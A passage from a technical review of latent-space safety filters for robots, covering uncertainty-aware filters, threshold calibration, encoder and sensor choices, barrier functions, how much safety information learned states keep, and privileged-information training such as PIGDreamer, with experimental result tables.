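Gaps in the training data can make a filter too restrictive or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the car's data, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Leaving failures out of the data is more dangerous. In another car experiment, the world model had never been trained on one forbidden region. When an imagined rollout entered that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter would have let the car drive in.

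That example comes from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their remedy is to count unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train an ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state and use the disagreement between them as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, u. The margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

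where κ is a positive constant and ε is the highest uncertainty they accept. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative even if the predicted state looks safe. The Bellman equation then carries this warning back to earlier states, so the fallback policy learns to avoid situations that lead to unfamiliar ones. ActSafe also penalises disagreement, but during exploration, whereas this filter learns from a fixed set of recordings.

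The uncertainty has to cover the action as well as the state, because after the imagined jump the car is in a familiar place and only the transition that led there is suspicious. A version that checked only whether the latent state looked familiar did much worse.

Seo and colleagues then added different numbers of random trajectories to 1,000 safe ones for the car. With none added, the original filter separated safe from unsafe states with 50% accuracy, counting both classes equally, which is no better than chance. The uncertainty-aware filter reached 84%. With 500 or more random trajectories, both filters reached 97%. Accounting for uncertainty therefore helps most when the recordings contain few failures.

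They also simulated an arm that has to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top one lands on the bottom one. Each filter had 1,000 runs:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not finished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, but random noise also counts as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

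The last row shows why the measure should cover only epistemic uncertainty. Counting noise as well prevented a few more failures, but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

How much a filter helps also depends on the policy it supervises. With a policy that imitated 200 safe demonstrations, the original filter raised failures from 44% to 51%, while the uncertainty-aware filter cut them to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished. A filter that misjudges danger can evidently increase failures by replacing good actions with bad ones.

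In a test on a real robot arm, 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower were replayed. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the original filter but in only 8% with the new one. This is a good test of whether a filter prevents failures, but it gives little evidence of how often the filter would obstruct a competent player.

Sometimes even the fallback action is too uncertain, for example when the tower looks quite different from those in training. In that case, Seo and colleagues have the robot stop and ask for human help. They warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations.

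### Setting the constraint with a picture

The filters described so far have a fixed definition of failure, but a robot that clears a table may have to keep crumbs away from a laptop one day and a notebook the next. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let the user specify the constraint with an image of the outcome to avoid. The margin is the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and that image's latent state. During training, they draw the forbidden image at random from the recordings, so one value network learns to handle many constraints.

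Comparing raw latent states works poorly because two images can be similar in ways unrelated to the danger. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network that maps latent states to a space where similarity reflects, for instance, the distance between the car's positions. Across 50 forbidden positions, the filter separated safe from unsafe states with 94% accuracy, compared with 76% without this network. A filter trained for one fixed position reached 97%, so handling many positions reduced accuracy only slightly.

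The filter also ran on a real arm that swept small objects across a table. In 30 replayed sequences, each with its own forbidden region, the objects came too close to it less than 2% of the time. Three separate filters with fixed regions did worse, and none detected a forbidden area that lay between two of those regions.

The user can forbid a situation only if its image resembles those in the world model's training data. The similarity network also needs recordings labelled with object positions.

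### Calibrating the threshold

Every filter needs a threshold, and a poorly chosen one either lets unsafe actions through or blocks safe ones. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from held-out cases. SLS² uses the same statistical method to compute its error margins.

Suppose a filter gives each situation a danger score and raises an alarm if the score is at or above a threshold. The developers have 99 held-out situations known to be unsafe, and they want the filter to miss at most 5% of unsafe situations. They set the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores. If the five lowest scores are 0.31, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.52, the threshold is 0.52.

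This works because a new unsafe situation of the same kind, ranked with the others, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the five lowest, which has a 5% probability. To limit the probability of a miss to 1%, the threshold would have to drop to the lowest score, 0.31, and the filter would raise more alarms.

The argument requires the new case and the 99 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames generally are not, and neither are old cases and one with a new kind of hazard. Like the SLS² planner, the filter can violate the assumption by steering the robot into situations that differ from the old cases.

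Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is narrow:

- It concerns one case at a time. A robot that meets 20 independent unsafe situations, each with a 5% chance of a miss, has a 64% chance of at least one miss.
- It is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the true detection rate for a particular set typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.
- It does not limit false alarms. A filter that raised an alarm at every step would satisfy it.

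In *AnySafe*, the unsafe cases are pairs of images that show nearly the same situation, such as two car positions less than half a metre apart. The guarantee covers the similarity score for an average pair, so detection may be worse for a particular forbidden image. Agrawal and colleagues then apply the threshold to the learned value, assuming its errors are small, but no statistical guarantee covers that step. Still, the calibration did control the size of the forbidden area. When they calibrated for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

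Seo and colleagues calibrate in the opposite direction, to limit false alarms. They cannot collect examples of unforeseen failures, so they use held-out runs from the same source as the training data and choose the threshold ε so that few familiar steps count as unfamiliar. They treat each run as one case because the steps within it depend on each other. For Jenga, they used 30 runs and levels of 10%, which gives a probability of at least 90% that at least 90% of the steps in a new run from that source stay below the threshold. This calibration does not bound how many dangers the filter misses.

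In their car experiment, the filter was 94% accurate with the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the accuracy to 71%, and lowering it by the same amount reduced the accuracy to 90%.

### Which encoder, and which sensor?

A filter also depends on what its encoder extracts from the image. In their comparison of encoders, Tabbara and colleagues found that a good failure classifier does not ensure a good filter. A fine-tuned DINOv2 that kept the features of every image patch gave one of the best classifiers on three tasks, but never the filter with the fewest violations. This makes sense, because the value network has to predict failures before they happen, while a classifier only has to recognise them afterwards.

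They also compared two ways of checking an action. One predicts the next latent state and evaluates it, as in the method of Nakamura and colleagues. The other uses a critic that rates the action directly, without a prediction. On a task where a simulated humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl, the better choice depended on the encoder. The table gives violations per episode with frozen encoders:

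| Encoder | With prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, all patches | 1.86 | 3.52 |
| R3M, trained on first-person video | 8.14 | 1.88 |
| No filter | 4.98 | 4.98 |

R3M evidently captured the danger but was a poor basis for predicting movement, and the filter that relied on those predictions performed worse than no filter. Even the slowest filter took only 19.3 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for 50 checks a second.

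Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, tested how much the sensor matters. The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, which had to walk to a target past one or two blue bins. The filter adjusted only its forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, and left the joints to an existing walking controller. The filter trained in simulation, and Li then fine-tuned it on 157 recordings of the real robot under remote control. The percentages show how many runs ended in a collision when the filter rated actions directly:

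| Sensor | Simulation | Real robot, before fine-tuning | Real robot, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Lidar | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Camera and lidar | 18% | 20% | 10% |

On the real robot, Li placed a bin close to the straight path, so the robot was expected to hit it without the filter. Only ten layouts were tested, so each counts for ten percentage points. The simulated figures are also approximate, since the success and collision rates without a filter add up to 104%, even though a run with a collision cannot count as a success.

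On the real robot, the camera filter still did much worse than the lidar one. Adding a world model to the camera filter only reduced collisions after fine-tuning from five in ten to four in ten. The camera faced forwards and tilted down by about 42 degrees, while the lidar covered the full circle and measured distance directly. The latent state was also an average over the last ten frames, or two thirds of a second of video, so the filter could soon lose track of a bin that had left the picture.

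### Building the rule into the policy

A filter corrects a finished policy. The alternative is to make the policy respect the step-wise rule while it learns. Zhan and colleagues do this with a latent barrier function, B(z), which they train together with the policy. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(z) > 0 in every safe latent state;
- B(z) < 0 in every unsafe one;
- B(z′) − B(z) + αB(z′) > 0, where z′ is the expected next state under the current policy.

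If α is a positive constant, the third condition is the same as B(z′) > B(z)/(1 + α). With α = 0.25, a positive B can lose at most a fifth of its value per step. Starting from 1, B stays above 0.8 after one step and above 0.64 after two, and it never reaches zero, so the robot never becomes unsafe. If the robot is already in an unsafe state with B = −1, the next value must be above −0.8, so the robot moves back towards safety.

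The conditions conflict in states from which failure is unavoidable. The skidding robot has not fallen, so B should be positive, but the next state is a fall, where B must be negative, so the third condition fails. The barrier function can satisfy all three conditions only if the policy stays out of such states. Training pushes the policy to avoid them by adding a penalty for each broken condition to the policy's loss, and the gradients adjust the barrier function and the policy at the same time. A network that predicts violations supplies the "safe" and "unsafe" labels for imagined states.

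The result is less flexible than a filter. The third condition refers to one policy, so the barrier function cannot simply be used to check another policy's actions. There is also nothing to override a dangerous action when the policy is deployed.

Zhan and colleagues tested the method on the six SG6 tasks with 64 by 64 images. It had a lower final cost than LAMBDA and Safe SLAC on every task, and a lower total cost during training on every task except PointGoal2. It earned about as much reward as the other methods, except on PointPush1, where the methods without a world model earned more. Part of the difference in cost may arise because LAMBDA and Safe SLAC are designed to keep cost within a budget, not to minimize it.

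The barrier function does not formally guarantee safety, because its conditions apply to expected latent states that a network infers from incomplete images. Zhan and colleagues consider some violations unavoidable for a robot with a single forward-facing camera in unknown surroundings.

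## How can one tell whether the learned state contains the danger?

Planners, safety critics and filters all work from the latent state, so none of them can respond to a hazard that is missing from it. Collision rates alone do not show that this is the problem, because a badly trained policy also collides. Several recent studies therefore test the latent state itself, measuring how well it separates safe situations from unsafe ones and how many safe actions a robot has to give up when the two overlap.

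### Lost at the camera or lost in the encoder

The encoder may drop a vase that covers only four pixels of the image, but a better encoder can recover it. A vase behind the robot isn't in the image at all, so the robot needs to use another sensor, look behind itself, or remember an earlier image to detect it.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) proves that a robot's sensor puts an upper limit on the expected reward of any policy, however large its network and however it was trained. The limit depends on how much information the sensor gives about the state and on how much reward the robot could earn without the sensor. It can be loose. Suppose a robot at the blind corner only has to guess whether the obstacle is there. Without a camera, it is right 80% of the time if it always guesses "free". The 90% camera raises this to 90%, but the simplest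 version of the limit would allow 100%. The limit can therefore prove that a sensor is too poor for a task, but not that it is good enough.

An encoder can lose information even when its training appears to have gone perfectly. Take a system with two quantities, x and y, that an action a changes as follows:

x′ = 0.5x + a and y′ = 1.1y + a.

An encoder that keeps only x can predict its own next latent state without error, even though that state omits y, which grows by 10% per step unless the robot corrects it. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the training loss of a common type of world model without a decoder can reach its minimum while the encoder drops every quantity that, like y, grows unless corrected. The usual protection against collapse does not prevent this, because x alone varies enough to satisfy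 it.

One proposed remedy is an extra loss that makes the model reconstruct the actions taken between two latent states. For linear systems, exact reconstruction provably preserves everything the actions can influence within a fixed number of steps. The proof does not cover an obstacle that stands still whatever the robot does.

A rough way to check whether the encoder has lost information is to freeze it, train a new decoder on its output and look at the decoded images. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) reports this test for three world models on robot-arm tasks. For two of them, the decoder recovered the general layout but blurred or distorted parts of the robot and the objects, even with 24 layers instead of 12. The latent state may still have contained these details in a form that the decoder could not use, so a blurred image suggests that the encoder lost information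 but does not prove it.

### When safe and unsafe situations share a latent state

If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, any rule that depends only on that state must choose the same action, or the same action probabilities, in both. It will be too cautious in the safe situation or too risky in the unsafe one. Training the policy, critic or filter further can't change this.

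In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) simulated two runs of a pole balanced on a cart. The cart has to stay within two metres of the centre of its track, but the encoder keeps only the angle and angular speed of the pole. The pole started at the same angle in both runs, but one cart started at rest in the centre and the other started 1.5 metres out and moving. The cart that started off-centre left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other left at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. The latent states and actions were identical in the two runs, even though between those times one cart was off the track and the other was still on it.

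The prediction errors were identical too, so a popular kind of alarm, one based on prediction error, would not work here. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation and becomes more cautious when they differ. This helps when the model predicts the wrong future, but in the cart example the model can predict the pole accurately, so the filter would have no error to detect.

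A quantity missing from the latent state does no harm if safety does not depend on it. If it decays on its own, or if its effect on safety is bounded, a filter can allow for it with a fixed margin. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove that no margin is large enough when the quantity leaves no trace in the latent state, grows without limit and makes the situation less and less safe as it grows.

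### Overheated wax and spilled rice

Real cameras usually give some clue to the danger, so only part of the information is lost. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025; revised October 2026) studies two such cases with real robot arms. It distinguishes two problems. In an estimation gap, the latent state does not show whether the present situation is safe. In a prediction gap, the latent state shows a failure once it has happened, but the world model cannot predict it.

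The wax task has an estimation gap. A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter has to lift the pan before the wax overheats. An infrared camera measures the heat directly, while a colour camera shows little until some of the wax has melted. Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings in which a person controlled the arm. In 20 trials of each filter, the one with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter left it on the hotplate 17 times.

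A simulation suggests why a filter would do nothing. A vehicle starts on a hot plate, and the burn becomes visible in colour images only after the vehicle drives off. A filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the plate, even though it went on heating up. The filter had learned to avoid visible burns rather than the burning itself, so it rated staying as safer than leaving. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle off in time.

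In the rice task, an arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. Spilled rice is easy to see, but before a spill the colour camera can't show whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor gives some indication. Kim and colleagues recorded 50 spills from a full bottle. The colour-only model often failed to predict them, and it gave many of them a lower probability than the model with touch did.

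This barely showed in the average scores. Over all 16-step test predictions, the colour-only model had an F1 score of 0.988 and the model with touch had 0.991, where 1 is perfect. The model with touch was right about three times as often when the two disagreed, but they disagreed in only about 1% of cases, too few to change the average much.

### How much does an image reveal about safety?

To detect an estimation gap before the robot acts, Kim and colleagues estimate mutual information. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X the observation. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the label is without the observation, and H(Y | X) measures how uncertain it remains with it. The share of the uncertainty that the observation removes is

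I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y).

The measure is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it leaves no uncertainty. The estimate comes from freezing the encoder, training a linear classifier on its output, and using the classifier's average log loss in place of H(Y | X). No classifier can have a lower expected log loss than the true conditional probabilities, so the estimate is a lower bound on the measure, apart from sampling error.

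| | Colour | Infrared | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Wax: accuracy | 87.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| Vehicle: share of uncertainty removed | 0.182 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Vehicle: accuracy | 86.4% | 98.2% | 98.1% |

When most situations are safe, a classifier can be accurate without detecting any danger. At the blind corner, a robot that has learned nothing can be right 80% of the time by always predicting "free". The 90% camera adds only ten percentage points of accuracy, but it removes about half of the uncertainty. On the wax images, the colour camera's 87% accuracy is almost as high as the infrared camera's, but if 13% of the images were unsafe, a classifier that called every image safe would also score 87%.

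Balanced accuracy partly corrects this by giving the safe and unsafe classes equal weight. For the vehicle, it was 73.8% with colour and 96.6% with infrared.

The estimate has its own weaknesses. In the vehicle task it fell slightly when colour was added to infrared, although extra data can't remove information, so differences this small are not meaningful. The wax estimate rests on only four test recordings. A low value also doesn't show where the information was lost, because the classifier is given the encoder's output and not the image. The estimate covers only single observations, while a world model with memory may infer more from a sequence. Kim and colleagues recommend also checking the model's predictions of future failures.

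### What the two remedies cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that receives only colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images too. This is a form of training with privileged information, because the infrared images are needed only during training. The table compares the three filters. Its last column gives the brightness of the wax in the infrared image when the filter took over, and the wax counts as overheated above 0.75.

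| World model | Pan lifted | Brightness at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour only, but trained to reconstruct both | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The third filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But it still could not detect how hot the wax was, so it took over earlier on average and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared. In a kitchen, that would mean taking food off the heat too soon.

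Its encoder also scored only 0.15 on the mutual-information measure, no better than the colour-only model, but its F1 score for predicting future failures was 0.943, close to the 0.986 of the model with infrared. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, which is enough to choose the right action, but not how close the danger was. Kim and colleagues can't tell whether the improvement came from a better latent state or from better predictions of how it changes. Either way, a safe policy was possible despite the low mutual-information score.

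For the rice, they kept the world model and recalibrated the filter's threshold on the 50 spills, aiming to let through at most 12% of the action sequences that cause one. The threshold became the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted spill probabilities. That was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the colour-only model, which had given some real spills almost no chance of happening. Each filter then faced 50 full and 50 empty bottles:

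| Filter | Full bottle: pour allowed | Empty bottle: pour allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the 12% target, so calibration corrected the optimism. To get there, the colour-only filter also blocked 82% of the harmless pours. It treated full and empty bottles almost alike, as one would expect if its latent state represents them similarly.

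### Counting the safe actions that a filter must refuse

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) express this conservatism as a number that can be counted from recordings. They call an action a hazard if it leads to a collision during the action or while the robot brakes afterwards. Because a neural network almost never maps two images to exactly the same latent state, they group similar pairs of latent state and action into cells and consider filters that make one decision per cell.

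The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. Suppose the recordings contain 100 safe actions and ten hazards:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 15 + 5)/100 = 50%.

The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse if it accepts no recorded hazard. To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe actions in those cells, so it refuses at least the overlap. A filter that refuses only these cells refuses exactly the overlap, so the minimum is attainable.

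In the example, the single hazard in cell B accounts for 30 of the 50 refusals. A designer who can tolerate some hazards has more options:

| Cells refused | Safe actions refused | Hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 of 10 |
| D | 5% | 5 of 10 |
| C and D | 20% | 1 of 10 |
| B, C and D | 50% | 0 of 10 |

The representation determines which trade-offs between reward and safety are possible before any policy is trained. A penalty on accepted hazards only selects a row of the table. If accepting a hazard counts as much as refusing 20 safe actions, the best choice is to refuse C and D. If it counts as much as refusing more than 30, the best choice is to refuse B as well. A Lagrange multiplier has the same effect in training. To accept no hazard and refuse fewer than half of the safe actions, the designer would need an encoder that separates the one hazard in cell B from the 30 safe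 actions in the same cell. A policy can still help by steering the robot into cell A more often, but it cannot change what the other cells contain.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, also choose the best decision for each cell and compare the result with that of a controller that knows the full state. They call the difference the information gap. Two further gaps can make a real controller perform even worse, one because its rules are too simple to use the information it has and the other because training fitted those rules badly. Of the three, only the information gap requires a different input to close it. Li and Shen developed the method for controllers that decide whether a language model should help, ask a question or refuse, but the split applies equally to robots.

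### Three places to put the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze in which a block stands at a random position. The encoders receive two consecutive 64 by 64 images along with the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the block. The designs differ in where the labels "safe" and "hazard" enter the training:

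- The first trains a classifier on the planner's latent state and leaves the world model unchanged.
- The second adds the labels to the world model's own training loss, much as SafeDreamer does with its cost head.
- The third trains a separate encoder on the labels and uses it only for the filter.

They divided each latent state into 100 groups and the actions into nine, and counted the overlap. They also built 600 scene pairs that differed only in the block's position, so the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. They then trained a classifier of the same size on each latent state and calibrated it to accept 2% of hazards.

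| | Planner's latent state | Labels in the world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs in the same cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs that the filter told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

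The planner's encoder had discarded information about the block, although the block was plainly visible in the camera image. The latent states of two paired scenes were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those of unrelated scenes. The world model had been trained to reconstruct actions, as Toso and colleagues recommend. That training did not preserve information about the block, possibly because the block does not move when the robot acts.

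The last two rows show how an average guarantee can hide a high error rate on one type of hazard. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended. The filter on the planner's latent state reached that average by accepting very few of the hazards from the walls, which never move, but it accepted about one in seven of the hazards that the block caused.

The overlap depends on how finely one divides the latent state. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% with 50 groups and 37% with 200. If every recorded action had its own group, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. A single figure therefore means little, but comparing encoders at the same number of groups can be informative. The separate encoder had by far the lowest overlap at all three group counts, while the order of the other two encoders varied.

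The overlap also does not limit what a trained classifier can do, because a classifier can make different decisions within a cell. That is how the first filter could refuse 30% of safe actions with an overlap of 96%. The next table shows the share of safe actions refused at three levels of strictness, and adds a classifier that received the true positions of the ball and the block:

| Hazards the filter may accept | Planner's latent state | Labels in the world model | Separate encoder | True state |
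|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% | 25.9% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 5.0% |

The choice of representation matters most when the limit is strict, and makes no difference at a limit of 20%. At the blind corner, too, a poor latent state caused the largest loss when the budget was tight.

The last column shows that a classifier can refuse safe actions for reasons other than missing information. The true state contains everything relevant, yet the classifier that used it refused more safe actions than the one that used the separate encoder. In Li and Shen's terms, the cause must have been the rules or the fitting. A small classifier has to work out from raw coordinates whether the ball will hit something, whereas the separate encoder has already learned features for that purpose. The scene pairs give clearer evidence of what a latent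 state lacks, because only the block differs between the two scenes in each pair.

The poor result for labels in the world model is a concern for agents with a cost head, but it comes from one training run with a single weight on the labels. In the earlier *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained 30 encoders for the cart and pole with an extra loss for recovering the cart's position and 30 without it. The extra loss cut the typical error in that position from 13.9 to 0.6 centimetres without making the encoders worse at imitating the expert controller. However, the weight on the loss was ten instead of one, and the encoders received the true state instead of images, which made the position much easier to preserve.

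The separate encoder's advantage may come partly from differences other than its separation. It used a different type of network, had a latent state of 20 numbers instead of 192, and also learned to predict a braking time. Training the same network inside and outside the world model would show how much the separation contributes.

In the last experiment, Mootz and colleagues ran the same planner with each filter for 150 episodes. Goals count only for the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal:

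| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short of the goal | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels in the world model | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The planner and the calibration level were the same throughout, but the share of goals reached ranged from 32% to 72% depending on the latent state the filter used. The separate encoder prevented most collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. It allowed more wall contacts than the other filters, partly because they stopped the ball more often, which gave it fewer chances to hit anything. The 2% limit does not strictly apply in this experiment, since Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions, and a planner proposes different ones.

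## Can extra information during training make up for a limited view?

A robot that trains in a simulator can use information it won't have after training, such as the positions of vases outside its camera's view. Asymmetric training gives this privileged information to parts of the agent that are used only during training, such as the critics, while the policy receives only images. This can teach the agent to make better use of its camera, but it can't reveal a danger that no past or present image gives any sign of.

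### What a student cannot copy from its teacher

In distillation, the most direct method, a teacher policy first learns with the privileged information, and a student policy then learns to imitate it from images. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, note that this takes less computation than ordinary reinforcement learning but has well-documented failure modes. The main one is the imitation gap. If the teacher's decisions depend on information that the student cannot infer, the student cannot learn to reproduce them, however long it trains.

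A student that imitates a perfectly safe teacher can still be unsafe if it sees less than the teacher does. At the blind corner, a teacher that sees the obstacle drives fast when the way is free and slows down when it is not, so it never has a collision. A student whose camera is right 90% of the time can only match how often the teacher drives fast after each camera reading. It therefore drives fast 97% of the time after "clear" and 31% of the time after "obstacle", and hits an obstacle at about 7.5% of corners. Without a camera, it would drive fast 80% of the time and hit an obstacle at 16% of corners.

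The teacher also never demonstrates how to look for missing information, because it already has that information. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a block by touch alone. A teacher with a camera reaches straight for the block, while the student needs to feel its way around the table first.

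*RAIL* (2026) and *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) both restrict the teacher to information the student can also recover. Such a teacher would also have to slow down at the blind corner, and the student could copy that.

### Putting the information into the world model

*Informed POMDP* (2023) introduced Informed Dreamer, which has no teacher. It trains DreamerV3's latent state to predict the privileged information instead of the image, much as one of the wax filters learned to reconstruct infrared images. This often speeds up learning but hurts performance in some environments. The difficulty comes from the information gap, which is the part of the privileged information that the observations don't reveal. If an obstacle is equally likely to be on the left or the right and the camera shows neither side, a decoder that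 minimises squared error will predict that the obstacle is in the middle, even though it is never there.

Hu and colleagues' agent, Scaffolder, trains two world models, one on the ordinary observations and one that also receives readings from the privileged sensors. It generates imagined rollouts in the privileged model. At each step, a decoder turns the privileged latent state into the observation that the robot would receive, the ordinary model encodes that observation, and the policy acts on the result. The policy therefore trains with its own limited view in a more accurate simulation. A second policy, which uses the privileged sensors, collects half of the exploratory data.

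On ten simulated tasks, Scaffolder closed 79% of the performance gap between DreamerV3 with limited sensors and DreamerV3 with the extra sensors both during and after training. It learned to search for the block in a spiral, and a running robot learned to jump in a way that reduced collisions with hurdles it could not sense. Much of the benefit of the extra sensors apparently came from making these behaviours easier to learn. However, Scaffolder only maximises reward and sets no limit on safety cost.

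Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Reinformed Dreamer*, tried to get similar results with a single world model. They show that Informed Dreamer's training objective is a loose lower bound unless the observation already contains the privileged information, because its encoder never receives that information. Their agent adds a second encoder that receives it. The dynamics learn to predict the second encoder's latent state, and the ordinary encoder learns to match the dynamics' prediction. Over five seeds, Reinformed Dreamer matched or beat both DreamerV3 and Informed Dreamer in all but four environments. It took about 20% longer to train than DreamerV3, compared with roughly 80% to 120% longer for Scaffolder. These tests had no safety constraints either.

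### PIGDreamer, step by step

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, bring privileged information to safe learning from pixels. (Their lead author, Dongchi Huang, is not the Huang who led the work on SafeDreamer.) The designer picks the privileged information for each task. For a simulated quadrotor it includes the relative positions of the hazards and the goal, the robot's velocity and orientation, and its last three actions. Training works as follows:

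1. An ordinary world model infers a latent state s⁻ from images and actions. A privileged world model infers another, s⁺, from the privileged information.
2. An extra encoder combines the image and the privileged information into an informed state, s*. A decoder must reconstruct both from s*.
3. An alignment loss, based on the KL divergence, pulls s⁻ and s* towards each other.
4. The reward and cost heads make their predictions from the informed and privileged states, which hold more than the image does.
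5. In imagined rollouts, the policy chooses an action from s⁻, and both world models predict their next latent state from that same action. This continues for 15 steps.
6. A reward critic and a safety critic make their estimates from s⁻ and s⁺ together. The policy learns from these estimates under an augmented Lagrangian.

When deployed, the robot runs only the ordinary world model and the policy, without the privileged model, the extra encoder, the prediction heads or the critics.

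Step 3 can bring the latent state closer to a belief. The part of the loss that adjusts s⁻ pulls it toward the average of the s* distributions across situations that look the same to the robot. If s* always put its whole probability on "obstacle" or on "free", the best s⁻ after an "obstacle" reading would be 69% "obstacle" and 31% "free", which is the belief. With alignment, the latent state can therefore encode how large a risk is, even when the image doesn't show whether the danger is there. Alignment also avoids Informed Dreamer's problem, since s⁻ never has to reconstruct the privileged information.

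Step 5 has a possible weakness, because the two models share only their starting point and the actions. Suppose a rollout begins before the robot reads its camera at the corner. The privileged model's state already specifies whether there is an obstacle, but the ordinary model samples its imagined camera reading independently. An imagined "clear" reading would leave the risk at 20% instead of lowering it to 2.7%, and such rollouts would teach the policy that the camera is useless. Scaffolder avoids this by deriving the imagined observation from the privileged state. But when Huang, Wang and colleagues tried Scaffolder's procedure in PIGDreamer, it earned less reward on two of three tasks and more on the third, so the weakness may matter little in practice, where most rollouts start from recorded images that already show the relevant scene.

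### Results in Safety Gymnasium and GUARD

The main tests covered five Safety Gymnasium tasks with 64 by 64 images, a cost limit of 2 and three runs per task. Huang, Wang and colleagues report costs near zero and more reward than SafeDreamer overall. PointButton1 was an exception, but even an agent that kept using the privileged information did no better there, so the agent's problem on that task was not a lack of this kind of information.

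The costs are less certain than the summary suggests, because two tables in the paper give different results for PIGDreamer on the same tasks:

| Task | Reward, table with distillation | Cost | Reward, table with model-free methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 14.5 | 4.2 |
| PointButton1 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| PointPush1 | 17.1 | 1.2 | 15.6 | 0.4 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 18.2 | 6.8 |

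PIGDreamer's average cost is 1.3 in one table and 6.0 in the other, against a limit of 2. The paper does not explain the difference. Some of it could be chance, since there were only three runs per task, but these figures don't show whether PIGDreamer reliably meets the limit.

On GUARD, the group tested an ant-like robot in two tasks and a humanoid in a third. The next table gives averages over the three tasks, with a Lagrangian method added to the agents that lacked a safety constraint:

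| Agent | Reward | Cost | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer, no privileged information | 4.52 | 4.24 | – |
| Distillation | 1.08 | 11.87 | 43% |
| Informed Dreamer | 3.27 | 4.43 | 10% |
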